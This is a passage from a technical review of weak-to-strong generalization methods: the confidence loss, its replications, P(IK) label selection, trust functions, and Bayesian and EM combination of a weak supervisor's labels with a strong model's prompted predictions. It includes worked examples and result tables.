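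This derivation treats each example alone, but a real student uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose ten similar questions all have the true answer "yes", and the supervisor labels seven of them 0.80 and three of them 0.20. Early in training, the student can't distinguish the two groups, so it predicts roughly the average, 0.62, for all ten. If it trains only on weak labels, it may later learn what distinguishes the three mislabelled questions and drop to 0.20 on them. Under the confidence loss with α = 0.5, the target for those three is 0.60, so the student can learn the difference and still predict "yes".

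The same mechanism can make the student less accurate when most of the labels are wrong. In the earlier example with six labels of 0.20 and four of 0.80, the student starts by answering "no". The targets become 0.10 and 0.40, so the student answers "no" to all ten. With weak labels alone, it could eventually have learned the four correct ones.

With the half-batch threshold, whether a prediction counts as "yes" also depends on the other examples in the batch. An example with a prediction near the median may have a target of 0.65 in one batch and 0.15 in another.

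Reed and colleagues gave the student's predictions too little weight to produce two stable answers for a single example. Their labels put all the probability on one class, so at a weight of 0.2 the labeled class keeps at least 0.8 of the target. Their gains must have come from weakening the influence of wrong labels, so that correct labels on similar images could outweigh them.

### Multiplying instead of averaging

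Burns and colleagues also tried a product loss. Its target applies the product rule to the weak label and the student's current prediction, and they treated this target as a constant when computing gradients. In preliminary experiments, the loss consistently beat plain weak-label training on two language tasks, but it did poorly compared with the main confidence loss. Replacing the product with a geometric mean gave no improvement.

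The reason may be that the product rule adds the log-odds of the weak label and the student's prediction. A weak label of 0.30 has negative log-odds, so the target is always lower than the student's prediction, and the prediction keeps falling towards 0. With the geometric mean, the target is between the weak label and the student's prediction, so the prediction moves towards the weak label until the two are equal.

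The table shows where the prediction ends up when the weak label is 0.30, α is 0.5 where the method uses it, the threshold is fixed at 0.5, and nothing else affects the example.

| What the target contains | Start at 0.60 | Start at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak label only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Soft current prediction, held constant | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Soft current prediction, with gradients (entropy penalty) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
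| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | towards 0 | towards 0 |
| Hardened current prediction | 0.65 | 0.15 |

The gain from the product loss on two tasks must then come from something other than overruling individual labels, possibly from reducing the pull of labels that contradict a confident student. If the student predicts 0.95 and the weak label is 0.30, the product target is 0.89, so the gradient is 0.06, compared with 0.65 for the weak label alone. If the student predicts 0.60, the gradient is 0.21, compared with 0.30. Labels that contradict a confident prediction therefore have little effect in the short run, which gives the student time to learn from the other examples. Burns and colleagues also suggested that the product might be easier to adapt to tasks where the model generates text, because it needs no threshold computed across the batch.

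### Results on the OpenAI language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, where the gap between the two was widest, the confidence loss raised median PGR over the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues had tuned their methods only on smaller models and on 8 of the datasets, so tuning on the reported cases alone doesn't explain this result. However, they checked against true labels many times while developing their methods, which someone supervising a superhuman model could not do.

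For smaller students, the confidence loss performed slightly worse than plain weak-label training. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, for example when the supervisor and student were close in size, or when larger models did worse even with true labels. This pattern fits the two-answer derivation. The confidence loss tends to preserve the answers the student has after warm-up, which is useful only if those answers are often right where the supervisor is wrong. A large pretrained model is more likely to have such answers than a small one.

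The students also agreed with their supervisors significantly less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

A further check used early stopping, which means ending training before the student has fully fitted its labels. For the widest gaps, when the student trained on weak labels alone, choosing the stopping point with the true labels instead of the weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points. With the confidence loss, the gain was only about 5 points. So students trained with the confidence loss lost much less to late copying of the supervisor's errors, as the example of the ten questions would predict.

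On seven of the tasks, Burns and colleagues prompted students with a few weakly labelled examples instead of fine-tuning them. For the largest students, this matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. The gain from the confidence loss therefore did not come merely from recovering what a prompt could produce.

The improvement nearly vanished on tasks where every question included the supervisor's answer. Average PGR with the confidence loss was around 0.8 on the original tasks and 0.046 on the modified ones, with an uncertainty of 0.108. Some of the modified tasks still showed a real gain. The average probably fell because a student can learn to copy the included answer within the first few steps. By the time α is high, its hardened predictions would already match the supervisor's answers, so mixing them into the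 target would change nothing. The confidence loss thus relies on the student learning the task faster than it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

### EleutherAI's replication with smaller models

EleutherAI tested the loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student, with α = 0.5. Because each batch contained only one example, it set the threshold to the median of the 32 most recent predictions. It measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

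The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets with room for improvement. EleutherAI tested whether the typical effect was above zero. A paired *t*-test, which uses the average difference, gave *p* = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave *p* = 0.079. Neither result meets the usual 0.05 standard, even though both tests were one-sided, which makes a positive effect easier to detect.

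Those values may seem high given that the confidence loss helped on 16 of 21 datasets. If the loss had no effect and each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests also depend on the size of the differences, so their weaker results suggest that the drops on the remaining datasets were larger than the typical gain. On this evidence, the confidence loss helps slightly on most datasets and hurts more on a few.

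Scoring by ROC AUC may also hide some of the benefit, because it depends only on how the student ranks examples. A student that ranks them well but answers "yes" too often has a good AUC despite poor accuracy, so AUC would not show any gain from correcting that tendency with the median threshold.

EleutherAI's most important caveat is that it estimates its two models fall in a region of the OpenAI results where Burns and colleagues hadn't found a large effect either. The estimate assumes that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training compute grows with the square of model size. By the same rule, EleutherAI's student had about 250 times the compute of its supervisor, whereas compute across the OpenAI models varied by a factor of about 10 million. The replication therefore agrees with the original where the two overlap, but it doesn't test the jump from 25% to nearly 80%.

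The entropy penalty did no better, and neither did a confidence-window loss, which trained the student only on examples where its predictions were still uncertain. EleutherAI found none of the three modified losses convincingly better than cross-entropy.

EleutherAI's relabelling experiment updated the targets between training runs instead of during them, by training a fresh copy of the model on the labels of an already trained student. If the first student is more accurate than its supervisor on the training set, its labels are better than the supervisor's. A copy that imitated them perfectly would be no worse than the first student, and one that imitated them imperfectly might be better. However, two rounds brought no consistent improvement.

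Part of the reason may be that relabelling adds no new information. The new labels come only from a student trained on the old ones, so they can repeat the supervisor's mistakes, with nothing in the training set to contradict them. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student would settle on whichever way of sorting the examples it learns most easily, even if that is unrelated to the task. A more optimistic explanation it offers for its negative results is that plain weak-label training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks.

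### Letting the weight depend on confidence

The confidence loss uses the same α for every example once the warm-up is over. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced it with a weight computed separately for each image. They wanted the student to rely on its own answer when it was confident, and on the supervisor otherwise. Their formula is

$$\beta = \frac{e^{\text{CE}(s,\,\hat{s})}}{e^{\text{CE}(s,\,\hat{s})} + e^{\text{CE}(s,\,\hat{w})}}$$

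where ŝ is the student's hardened prediction, ŵ is the supervisor's, and β takes the place of α. The cross-entropy of a prediction against a hard label is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that label, so the exponentials simplify. If the student gives probability *a* to its own top answer and *b* to the supervisor's, then β = *b*/(*a* + *b*).

As printed, this formula does the opposite of what was intended. When the student and supervisor agree, *a* and *b* are equal and β is 0.5, its maximum. When they disagree, β falls as the student becomes more confident. If the supervisor's answer is "no", a student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 gets a weight of 0.45 on its own answer, while a student at 0.95 gets only 0.05. In the example with a weak label of 0.30, a student that leans towards "yes" would settle at 0.59 instead of 0.65, so it could still disagree with the supervisor,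 but only with low confidence.

In tests without true labels on the image datasets CIFAR-100, ImageNet and iNaturalist, the adaptive weight had a small reported gain over a fixed α, between 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Guo and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.9 in the fixed version and the temperature of the soft labels from 0.1 to 8 in the adaptive version. Accuracy changed less in the adaptive version, which would be a practical advantage when there are no true labels to tune on. But if the experiments used the formula as printed, neither the gain in accuracy nor its greater stability can come from trusting confident students more. They more likely come from β limiting how far the student can reinforce its own disagreements.

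*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested the fixed and adaptive versions of the confidence loss as baselines for a method that combines several supervisors. The fixed version was less accurate than plain weak-label training in six of seven text comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.57 percentage points, and the adaptive version was less accurate in all seven. On ImageNet, plain training reached 66.8% accuracy, the adaptive version 67.9% and the fixed version 68.3%. On three image datasets where the supervisor had trained on different data, the fixed version gained about a percentage point on two and lost about a point on the third.

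These comparisons are less thorough than a dedicated replication, and with three runs per setting, the small differences on text could be partly noise. Most of the students had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest, a 70-billion-parameter medical model, scored 27.54% with the confidence loss and 27.57% without it, but its supervisor was right on only 25.7% of the questions, so the model had little good supervision to learn from. Like EleutherAI's replication, the study suggests that the confidence loss does little for students of ordinary size on text. It does not test the much larger gain that Burns and colleagues found with GPT-4.

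## When should a confident student overrule the weak label?

The confidence loss gives the student's current answer the same weight in every target, whether or not that answer is likely to be right. Outright replacement uses either the student's answer or the weak label for each example, so it requires a way to judge which is more likely to be right.

The supervisor may be more reliable than even a highly confident student, so confidence alone doesn't justify overruling the weak label. Suppose the student answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 81% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the supervisor's. If the supervisor is right 65% of the time, the student is right in 70% of their disagreements. If the supervisor is right 84% of the time, the student is right in only 45% of them, so overruling would introduce more errors than it fixed. In general, the student is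 right in most disagreements on yes-or-no questions exactly when it is more accurate than the supervisor, even if their mistakes overlap.

### Estimating what the student can answer

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* estimates the student's reliability with a classifier called P(IK), short for the probability that "I know" the answer. The idea comes from Kadavath and colleagues, who found in 2022 that large models can learn to predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Training the classifier takes four steps:

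1. Take a dataset with true labels from another task. The main experiments use ARC, a set of school science questions.
2. Show the strong model four example questions, then sample its answer to a new one.
3. Mark the new question "know" if the answer is correct and "don't know" if it isn't.
4. Fine-tune the model, with an extra output layer, to predict that mark from the question.

The paper illustrates the scores with six items from SciQ, in which the model judges a proposed answer to a science question. "Cancer", as the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, scores 99.6%. "Acid snow", as what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain, scores 13.4%. The paper interprets low scores as a sign of harder problems. But all three high-scoring items propose a correct answer and all three low-scoring items propose a wrong one, so the score may partly track whether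 the proposed answer is correct, though six examples are too few to tell. If so, training would mostly use the student's own labels where the true answer is "yes" and the supervisor's labels where it is "no".

In each training batch, examples with a P(IK) above 0.8 get the label the strong model generates. The rest keep the weak label, slightly adjusted. The student trains on these labels and the P(IK) task together, so the scores can change during training and examples can move between groups.

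### Smoothing the remaining weak labels

The adjustment assumes that similar examples tend to have the same label. The paper calls it graph smoothing, because it treats the examples in a batch as points in a graph, connected by their similarity. For an example *i* below the threshold, the new label is

$$\tilde{w}_i = 0.9\,w_i + 0.1\sum_j a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{z_i\cdot z_k/0.1}}$$

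*w* is the weak label, and ℓ is the student's own answer for examples above the threshold and the weak label for those below it. Each *z* is the list of numbers that represents an example in the model's final layer. The product of two lists is larger when the examples are more similar, and dividing it by 0.1 concentrates the weight on the most similar examples.

Suppose an example has a weak label of 0.30, and every *z* has length 1. Two other examples have similarities to it of 0.9 and 0.8, and both have a student label of 1. A third has a similarity of 0.5 and a weak label of 0.20. The average also includes the example itself, which has a similarity of 1 and gets about 66% of the weight. The other three get 24%, 9% and under 1%. The average is 0.53. The new label is 90% of the weak label plus 10% of the average, which is 0.27 + 0.053, or 0.32.

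Smoothing keeps 90% of the total weight on the weak label, so it can only reverse a label that was already between about 0.44 and 0.56. Nearly all the overruling must therefore come from the P(IK) threshold.

### Results, and a change of sign on BoolQ

The main experiments used Qwen-14B as the student, with either GPT-2 or the larger Qwen-1.8B as its supervisor. Besides SciQ, the tests used BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and CosmosQA (commonsense reading comprehension). The table gives PGR in percent. The reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon losses measure the student's distance from the weak label in a different way, but neither adds the student's predictions to the target.

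| Training method | SciQ, GPT-2 | BoolQ, GPT-2 | CosmosQA, GPT-2 | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ, Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA, Qwen-1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 46 | 4 | 21 | 45 | 18 | 21 |
| Confidence loss | 61 | −11 | 27 | 59 | 33 | 21 |
| Product loss | 59 | −16 | 28 | 58 | 32 | 36 |
| Adaptive confidence loss | 32 | −8 | 3 | 60 | 26 | 9 |
| Reverse KL loss | 48 | 6 | 31 | 50 | 34 | 31 |
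| Jensen–Shannon loss | 53 | 4 | 21 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| Selection with P(IK) | 65 | 15 | 35 | 71 | 41 | 45 |

Selection came first in every column, though on BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B it beat the Jensen–Shannon loss by only 0.06 points of accuracy.

The BoolQ results are the most informative about when a student should overrule the weak label. With GPT-2's labels, plain training reached 65.9% accuracy, while the confidence loss reached only 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%. With Qwen-1.8B's labels, the confidence loss raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.5%. The product and adaptive losses also lowered accuracy with GPT-2's labels and raised it with Qwen-1.8B's. With GPT-2's labels, the two losses that leave the student's predictions out of the target stayed within half a point of plain training, so the harm probably came from reinforcing the student's own answers and not from an unlucky run.

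This fits the fact that the confidence loss preserves the answers the student has after warm-up. On BoolQ, plain training on GPT-2's labels left the student only one point better than its supervisor, so the student had corrected few of GPT-2's mistakes, and the confidence loss would reinforce the many it had copied. On SciQ, GPT-2's accuracy was about the same, at 64.7%, but plain training brought the student to 77.9%, and the confidence loss brought it to 82.2%. Poor labels alone therefore don't make the confidence loss backfire. How far the student has improved on them by the time its answers enter the target seems to matter more.

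That explanation doesn't account for all the results. With Qwen-1.8B's labels, plain training beat the supervisor by 1.9 points on BoolQ and 2.2 on CosmosQA, yet the confidence loss added 1.7 points on BoolQ and nothing on CosmosQA. Qwen-1.8B also comes from the same family as the student and GPT-2 doesn't, so the supervisors probably differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as in their error rates. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss helped most when the gap between supervisor and student was widest, but on BoolQ it did harm with the wider gap. Their largest student was GPT-4, which may have had better answers after warm-up even with very poor labels. Measuring the student's accuracy at the end of warm-up would test this, but the published comparison covers only final accuracy.

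Selection reached 68.6% on BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, 2.8 points above plain training. One likely reason for the gain is that P(IK) learns from true labels on another task, so GPT-2's mistakes can't affect it directly. Accuracy was still 21 points below the student's ceiling.

### How much of the gain comes from replacement?

Those true labels also complicate the comparison, because the selective student had them while the other students in the table trained on weak labels alone. The paper's ablations, which remove parts of the method one at a time, help separate the effect of the true labels from that of the rest of the method. They use the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

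| What the student trains on | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| Smoothed weak labels, without P(IK) | 89.86 | 82.28 | 81.36 |
| Weak labels and the P(IK) task | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
| The same, with replacement above 0.8 | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
| The full method, with smoothing as well | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |

In the third row, the student learns the P(IK) task but never uses the scores to change a label. This training alone produced about three quarters of the full method's gain on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA, and it matched or beat the confidence loss on all three. Replacing labels added 0.25, 0.55 and 0.85 points, respectively. The paper describes selection as the most important component, but its comparison removes both the P(IK) training and the label replacement.

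The gains in the second row are odd because smoothing barely changes the labels. Without P(IK), it still gained 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ, though nothing on CosmosQA. Many tiny adjustments may add up, or accuracy may vary by a point or more from run to run. If it varies that much, the gains from replacement are too small to rely on. The tables don't report the spread across runs.

Replacement may well contribute more with GPT-2, whose labels contain more errors, but the ablations don't cover that case. The threshold was 0.8 with both supervisors, which is close to Qwen-1.8B's accuracy of 79% to 84% but well above GPT-2's 65% to 67%. Since the student should overrule whenever it is more accurate than the supervisor, a lower threshold might have worked better with GPT-2.

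Theory also gives a reason to think the true labels matter. In the regression setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, neither training on the weak labels directly nor refining them meets the paper's conditions for success. P(IK) adds information found in neither the weak labels nor the student's answers, so it might correct errors that those two sources could not reveal.

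How useful P(IK) is depends on how well it transfers to the new task. After training on ARC, the classifier had a ROC AUC (50% is chance) of 89% on SciQ, 80% on CosmosQA and 79% on BoolQ. The main experiments used these three datasets because transfer worked best on them. The same classifier scored 64% on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, and 48% on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. It would therefore do no better than chance at choosing which labels to overrule on maths problems, and even training on GSM8K itself raised the score only to 69%.

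The choice of training set made less difference on the tasks where transfer worked. Training P(IK) on CosmosQA or Winogrande instead of ARC changed the student's final accuracy on SciQ and BoolQ by less than a point.

### Discarding labels instead of replacing them

If there are plenty of weak labels, a doubtful one can be dropped instead of replaced. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) estimate whether the supervisor is right without using the student's answer. They train a small neural network to take the supervisor's internal activations at the last token of its answer and output the probability that the answer is correct. This training uses a dataset with true labels, which usually differs from the target dataset but has the same format. They then train the student in the ordinary way on only the highest-scoring weak labels.

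For multiple-choice questions, they trained the network on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and applied it to five other datasets. The supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 52.6% accuracy on those datasets, but 98% of the labels the network selected were correct. The comparisons below use the same number of training examples and differ only in which examples the student trains on and where the labels come from. All figures are accuracy in percent.

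| Task, supervisor and student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Multiple choice, OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-13B | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

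On multiple choice, Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% before fine-tuning, and training on randomly chosen weak labels raised its accuracy most of the way to what it reached with true labels. OLMo2-13B started at 73.8% and gained less than a point from randomly chosen weak labels, so filtering made much more difference. Choosing the labels in which its supervisor, OLMo2-1B, was most confident raised OLMo2-13B to only 75.1%, or 77.9% with five examples in the supervisor's prompt. The supervisor's activations therefore contained information about its mistakes that its output probabilities did not.

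In the Qwen chess experiment, trusted weak labels beat true labels, although about 5% of them differed from the recorded solution. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak labels with the recorded moves, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but this only partly explains the advantage, because random puzzles of matching difficulty gave 35.9%. When the team checked the trusted moves that the dataset marked as wrong, a chess engine often rated them above the recorded solution.

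Discarding is hard to compare with replacement because replacement keeps every question and changes some labels, while discarding also changes which questions the student learns from. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not include replacement among their baselines, so it is unclear which would do better with the same supervisor and the same true labels.

Trust functions need a fair amount of labelled data too. On chess, the network's ROC AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. It was less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. A strict cut-off can also leave few labels to train on. In one demonstration, the researchers used a small labelled sample of the target data to set a cut-off that would keep the error rate below 10%, and only 16% of the weak labels passed.

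### Retraining on high-confidence examples

The student's confidence can also determine which examples to keep, without changing any labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested this on images with a misleading feature. In the Waterbirds dataset, for instance, most waterbirds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background. Only about 5% of the training images break this pattern.

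Their theory and experiments show that the student's advantage over its supervisor tends to shrink when the share of such exceptions differs between the supervisor's training data and the student's. Their remedy is to train the student on weak labels as usual, then retrain it on only the fraction of examples where it is most confident. The retraining still uses the supervisor's labels, so the student never overrules them outright.

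The retraining uses a loss that tolerates wrong labels, called generalised cross-entropy. If *u* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and *k* is a number between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1-u^k}{k}$$

As *k* approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger *k*, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *u*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *u* is the probability the student gives the weak label. With *k* = 0.7, a weak label keeps 93% of its usual influence if the student gives it a probability of 0.90, but only 4% if the student gives it 0.01. A label that a confident student contradicts is therefore almost ignored, but no other label replaces it.

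Liu and colleagues used four image datasets and trained only a final classification layer on top of frozen vision models. The misleading pattern appeared either only in the supervisor's data or only in the student's. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. The mean relative gain over ordinary weak-label training ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on ImageNet-9, a set of objects on altered backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-scoring group of images rose by a relative 21%. A grid search chose both *k* and the fraction of examples to keep, so the gains partly reflect tuning.

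When only the supervisor's data had the misleading pattern, the choice of examples mattered more than the loss. Retraining on all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. The student's most confident examples were almost all images that fit the pattern, and both supervisor and student nearly always classified them correctly. Letting the student overrule the supervisor on those examples would therefore have changed hardly any labels. The gain seems to have come from leaving out images that didn't fit the pattern, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. If the student's predictions replace weak labels only above a very strict confidence threshold, the threshold may select mostly examples on which the student and supervisor already agree.

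### Switching on the prompted prediction when agreement is low

Judging each label separately requires a reliability measure for each example. In *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead make one decision per batch of 128 images. They fine-tune CLIP on noisily labelled images and compare the given labels with the predictions that the frozen, original CLIP makes from the class names. If the two agree on a large enough share of the batch, the student trains on the given labels alone. Otherwise, it trains on a blend of the given labels and CLIP's probabilities, with a random mixing weight that averages 0.5.

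Low agreement between the given labels and the model's predictions can come mainly from bad labels or mainly from bad predictions. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 is 64%. If only 40% of the given labels are correct and the two sources' mistakes are unrelated, both are right on about 26% of images. They would also agree on about 26% of images if every given label were correct and CLIP were right only 26% of the time. The switch would treat both cases alike, although mixing in CLIP's predictions makes sense only when the given labels are the unreliable source.

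Blending the given labels with CLIP's own predictions beat using either alone on a version of mini-ImageNet with real labelling errors from the web. With 60% of the labels wrong and a moderate imbalance between classes, the switched method scored 82.8%, compared with 79.6% for training on the given labels and 77.1% for zero-shot CLIP. With 10% of the labels wrong, the gain over training on the given labels shrank to 0.4 points.

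The switched method failed badly when the label errors were both frequent and systematic. In one CIFAR-100 test, the researchers changed a share of each class's labels to one particular wrong class. With 40% changed, training on the given labels alone gave 62.5% accuracy and the switched method gave 67.4%, compared with 64.4% for zero-shot CLIP. With 60% changed, the first two accuracies fell to 21.6% and 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, the switched method reached 38.8%, compared with 87.2% for zero-shot CLIP. A loss designed for unbalanced classes improved these results considerably, but they stayed below CLIP's.

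At 60% label noise, the wrong class has more labels than the right one. In an equal blend, the average target then favours the right class only if CLIP gives it a probability at least 0.2 higher than the wrong one, and CLIP's probabilities may often have been too flat for that. Replacing the labels outright would have worked far better here. The agreement rate couldn't have revealed this, because it measures how often the labels and CLIP agree, not which is right. Li and colleagues chose their threshold by experiment and acknowledge that the switch can sometimes introduce misleading predictions when the noise is simple.

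## Can the prompted answer serve as a prior and the weak label as evidence?

Given an estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong, probabilistic combination uses Bayes' rule to calculate how far each weak label should move the prompted prediction. This replaces a fixed mixing weight or an agreement threshold.

### Bayes' rule for one weak label

Let *p* be the prompted prediction for "yes". It serves as the prior, the probability before the weak label counts for anything. The target is the posterior, the probability of "yes" in light of both:

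$$P(\text{yes}\mid\text{label}) = \frac{p\,P(\text{label}\mid\text{yes})}{p\,P(\text{label}\mid\text{yes}) + (1-p)\,P(\text{label}\mid\text{no})}$$

The conditional probabilities on the right measure how often the supervisor gives this label when the true answer is "yes" and when it is "no".

Suppose *p* is 0.90 and the weak label is "no". A supervisor that is right 70% of the time gives that label to 30% of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and 70% of those whose true answer is "no". The posterior probability of "yes" is then 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 0.79, so the answer stays "yes". If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, the posterior is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.095), or 0.32, and the answer changes to "no".

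If the supervisor is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, its label can reverse the prompted answer only when its accuracy is higher than the strong model's confidence. For example, a supervisor that is right 70% of the time can reverse only the answers that the strong model is less than 70% sure of. The product rule makes the same calculation with a weak label of 0.30, but it takes the 0.30 from the supervisor's stated confidence, whereas Bayes' rule requires the supervisor's actual error rate.

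Many supervisors are more reliable about one answer than the other. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives each annotator two accuracy rates, one for each true answer. In its work on medical scans, a classifier's prediction is the prior and radiologists' labels are the evidence. Suppose a cautious supervisor answers "yes" to 60% of the true "yes" questions and 5% of the true "no" questions. Its "yes" multiplies the odds by 12, which raises a prompted prediction of 0.20 to 0.75. Its "no" multiplies the odds by 0.42, which lowers a prediction of 0.90 to 0.79.

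The formula assumes that the two sources err independently given the true answer. Among questions whose true answer is "yes", for example, the supervisor must be just as likely to err when the prompted prediction is right as when it is wrong. Raykar and colleagues concede that this assumption does not hold in general, because almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer.

Language models badly violate the independence assumption. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99%. A posterior that assumes independence can even favour the wrong answer. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via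 Ising Models*, construct a case with three annotators in which it does so with near-certainty, even though it uses the correct error rate for each annotator.

### Estimating error rates without true labels

Nobody can measure the supervisor's error rates directly without true labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records, including five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery. They used expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating the error rates, and called it a "slow but sure way" to reach a solution.

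With a prompted prediction as the prior and one weak label per question, EM works like this:

1. Guess how often the supervisor answers "yes" when the true answer is "yes", and how often when it is "no".
2. Use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior for every question. This is the expectation step.
3. Re-estimate the two rates from the posteriors. A question with a posterior of 0.79 counts as 0.79 of a true "yes" and 0.21 of a true "no". This is the maximisation step.
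4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

Suppose the prompted prediction is 0.90 on 100 questions and 0.20 on another 100. The supervisor answers "yes" to 66 questions in the first group and 38 in the second. We start EM from the guess that the supervisor is right 90% of the time.

| Round | "Yes" rate when truth is "yes" | "Yes" rate when truth is "no" | Posterior for a prompted 0.90 and a weak "no" |
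|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 90% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 83% | 14% | 0.64 |
| 2 | 78% | 19% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 75% | 23% | 0.75 |
| Final | 70% | 30% | 0.79 |

In the first round, the posteriors add up to about 110 true "yes" answers, and about 91.5 of these belong to questions that the supervisor labelled "yes". Dividing 91.5 by 110 gives the new rate of 83%.

EM can find the rates because an accurate supervisor should answer "yes" more often where the prompted prediction is higher. If *a* is the supervisor's "yes" rate on true "yes" questions and *b* its rate on true "no" questions, the expected share of "yes" labels at a given *p* is

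$$a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

This is linear in *p*. Here it passes through 66% at *p* = 0.90 and 38% at *p* = 0.20, so it reaches 70% at *p* = 1 and 30% at *p* = 0, the final rates in the table.

### An overconfident prompt makes the supervisor look worse

This calculation assumes that the prompted probabilities are calibrated. Suppose instead that they are overconfident, and the true answer is "yes" for only 75% of the questions at 0.90 and for 35% of those at 0.20. A perfect supervisor would answer "yes" to exactly those shares. Extending the line as before, EM would estimate that the supervisor answers "yes" to 81% of the true "yes" questions and 24% of the true "no" questions. For a question with a prompted probability of 0.90 and a weak "no", the posterior probability of "yes" would then be 0.69, so EM would favor "yes" even though the supervisor's "no" is correct.

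Estimating the prompt's error rates as well would avoid this, but two sources don't provide enough information. Walter and Irwig (1988) count the unknowns in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Two yes-or-no sources have four error rates between them, and the overall share of true "yes" answers is a fifth unknown. The data give the frequencies of four combinations of answers, but only three are independent because the four must add up to the total. With three sources, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies.

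The problem is harder if the error rates vary from question to question. *InstanT*, a 2023 paper on semi-supervised learning, proves that two informative noisy labels are not enough to identify such rates. A method with one supervisor and one strong model therefore has to assume something about at least one of them.

More prompts or more models won't necessarily help, because the third source's errors have to be independent of the other two's. The nine models in Kohli's panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Answers from the same model under several prompts are likely to share even more errors.

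### How EM can reverse the labels

Without a prior for each question, EM cannot tell "yes" from "no". Suppose 60% of the true answers are "yes" and the supervisor is right 70% of the time. It answers "yes" to 54% of the questions. A supervisor that is wrong 70% of the time would produce the same 54% if only 40% of the true answers were "yes". Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) show in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* that exchanging the names of two categories always gives an equally good fit, however much data there is. They rule out the reversed solution with a constraint, such as requiring every right answer to be more probable than a wrong one.

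Prompted predictions usually keep EM from swapping "yes" and "no", because they give "yes" a higher probability on some questions than on others. But a systematically misleading prompt can cause the swap. Suppose the prompted probability of "yes" is 0.90 on some questions and 0.20 on the rest, but the true answer is "yes" for only 30% of the first group and for 70% of the second. Even if the supervisor were perfect, EM would estimate that it answers "yes" to 24% of the questions whose true answer is "yes" and 81% of those whose true answer is "no". Under Bayes' rule, each correct label would then count as evidence for the opposite answer.

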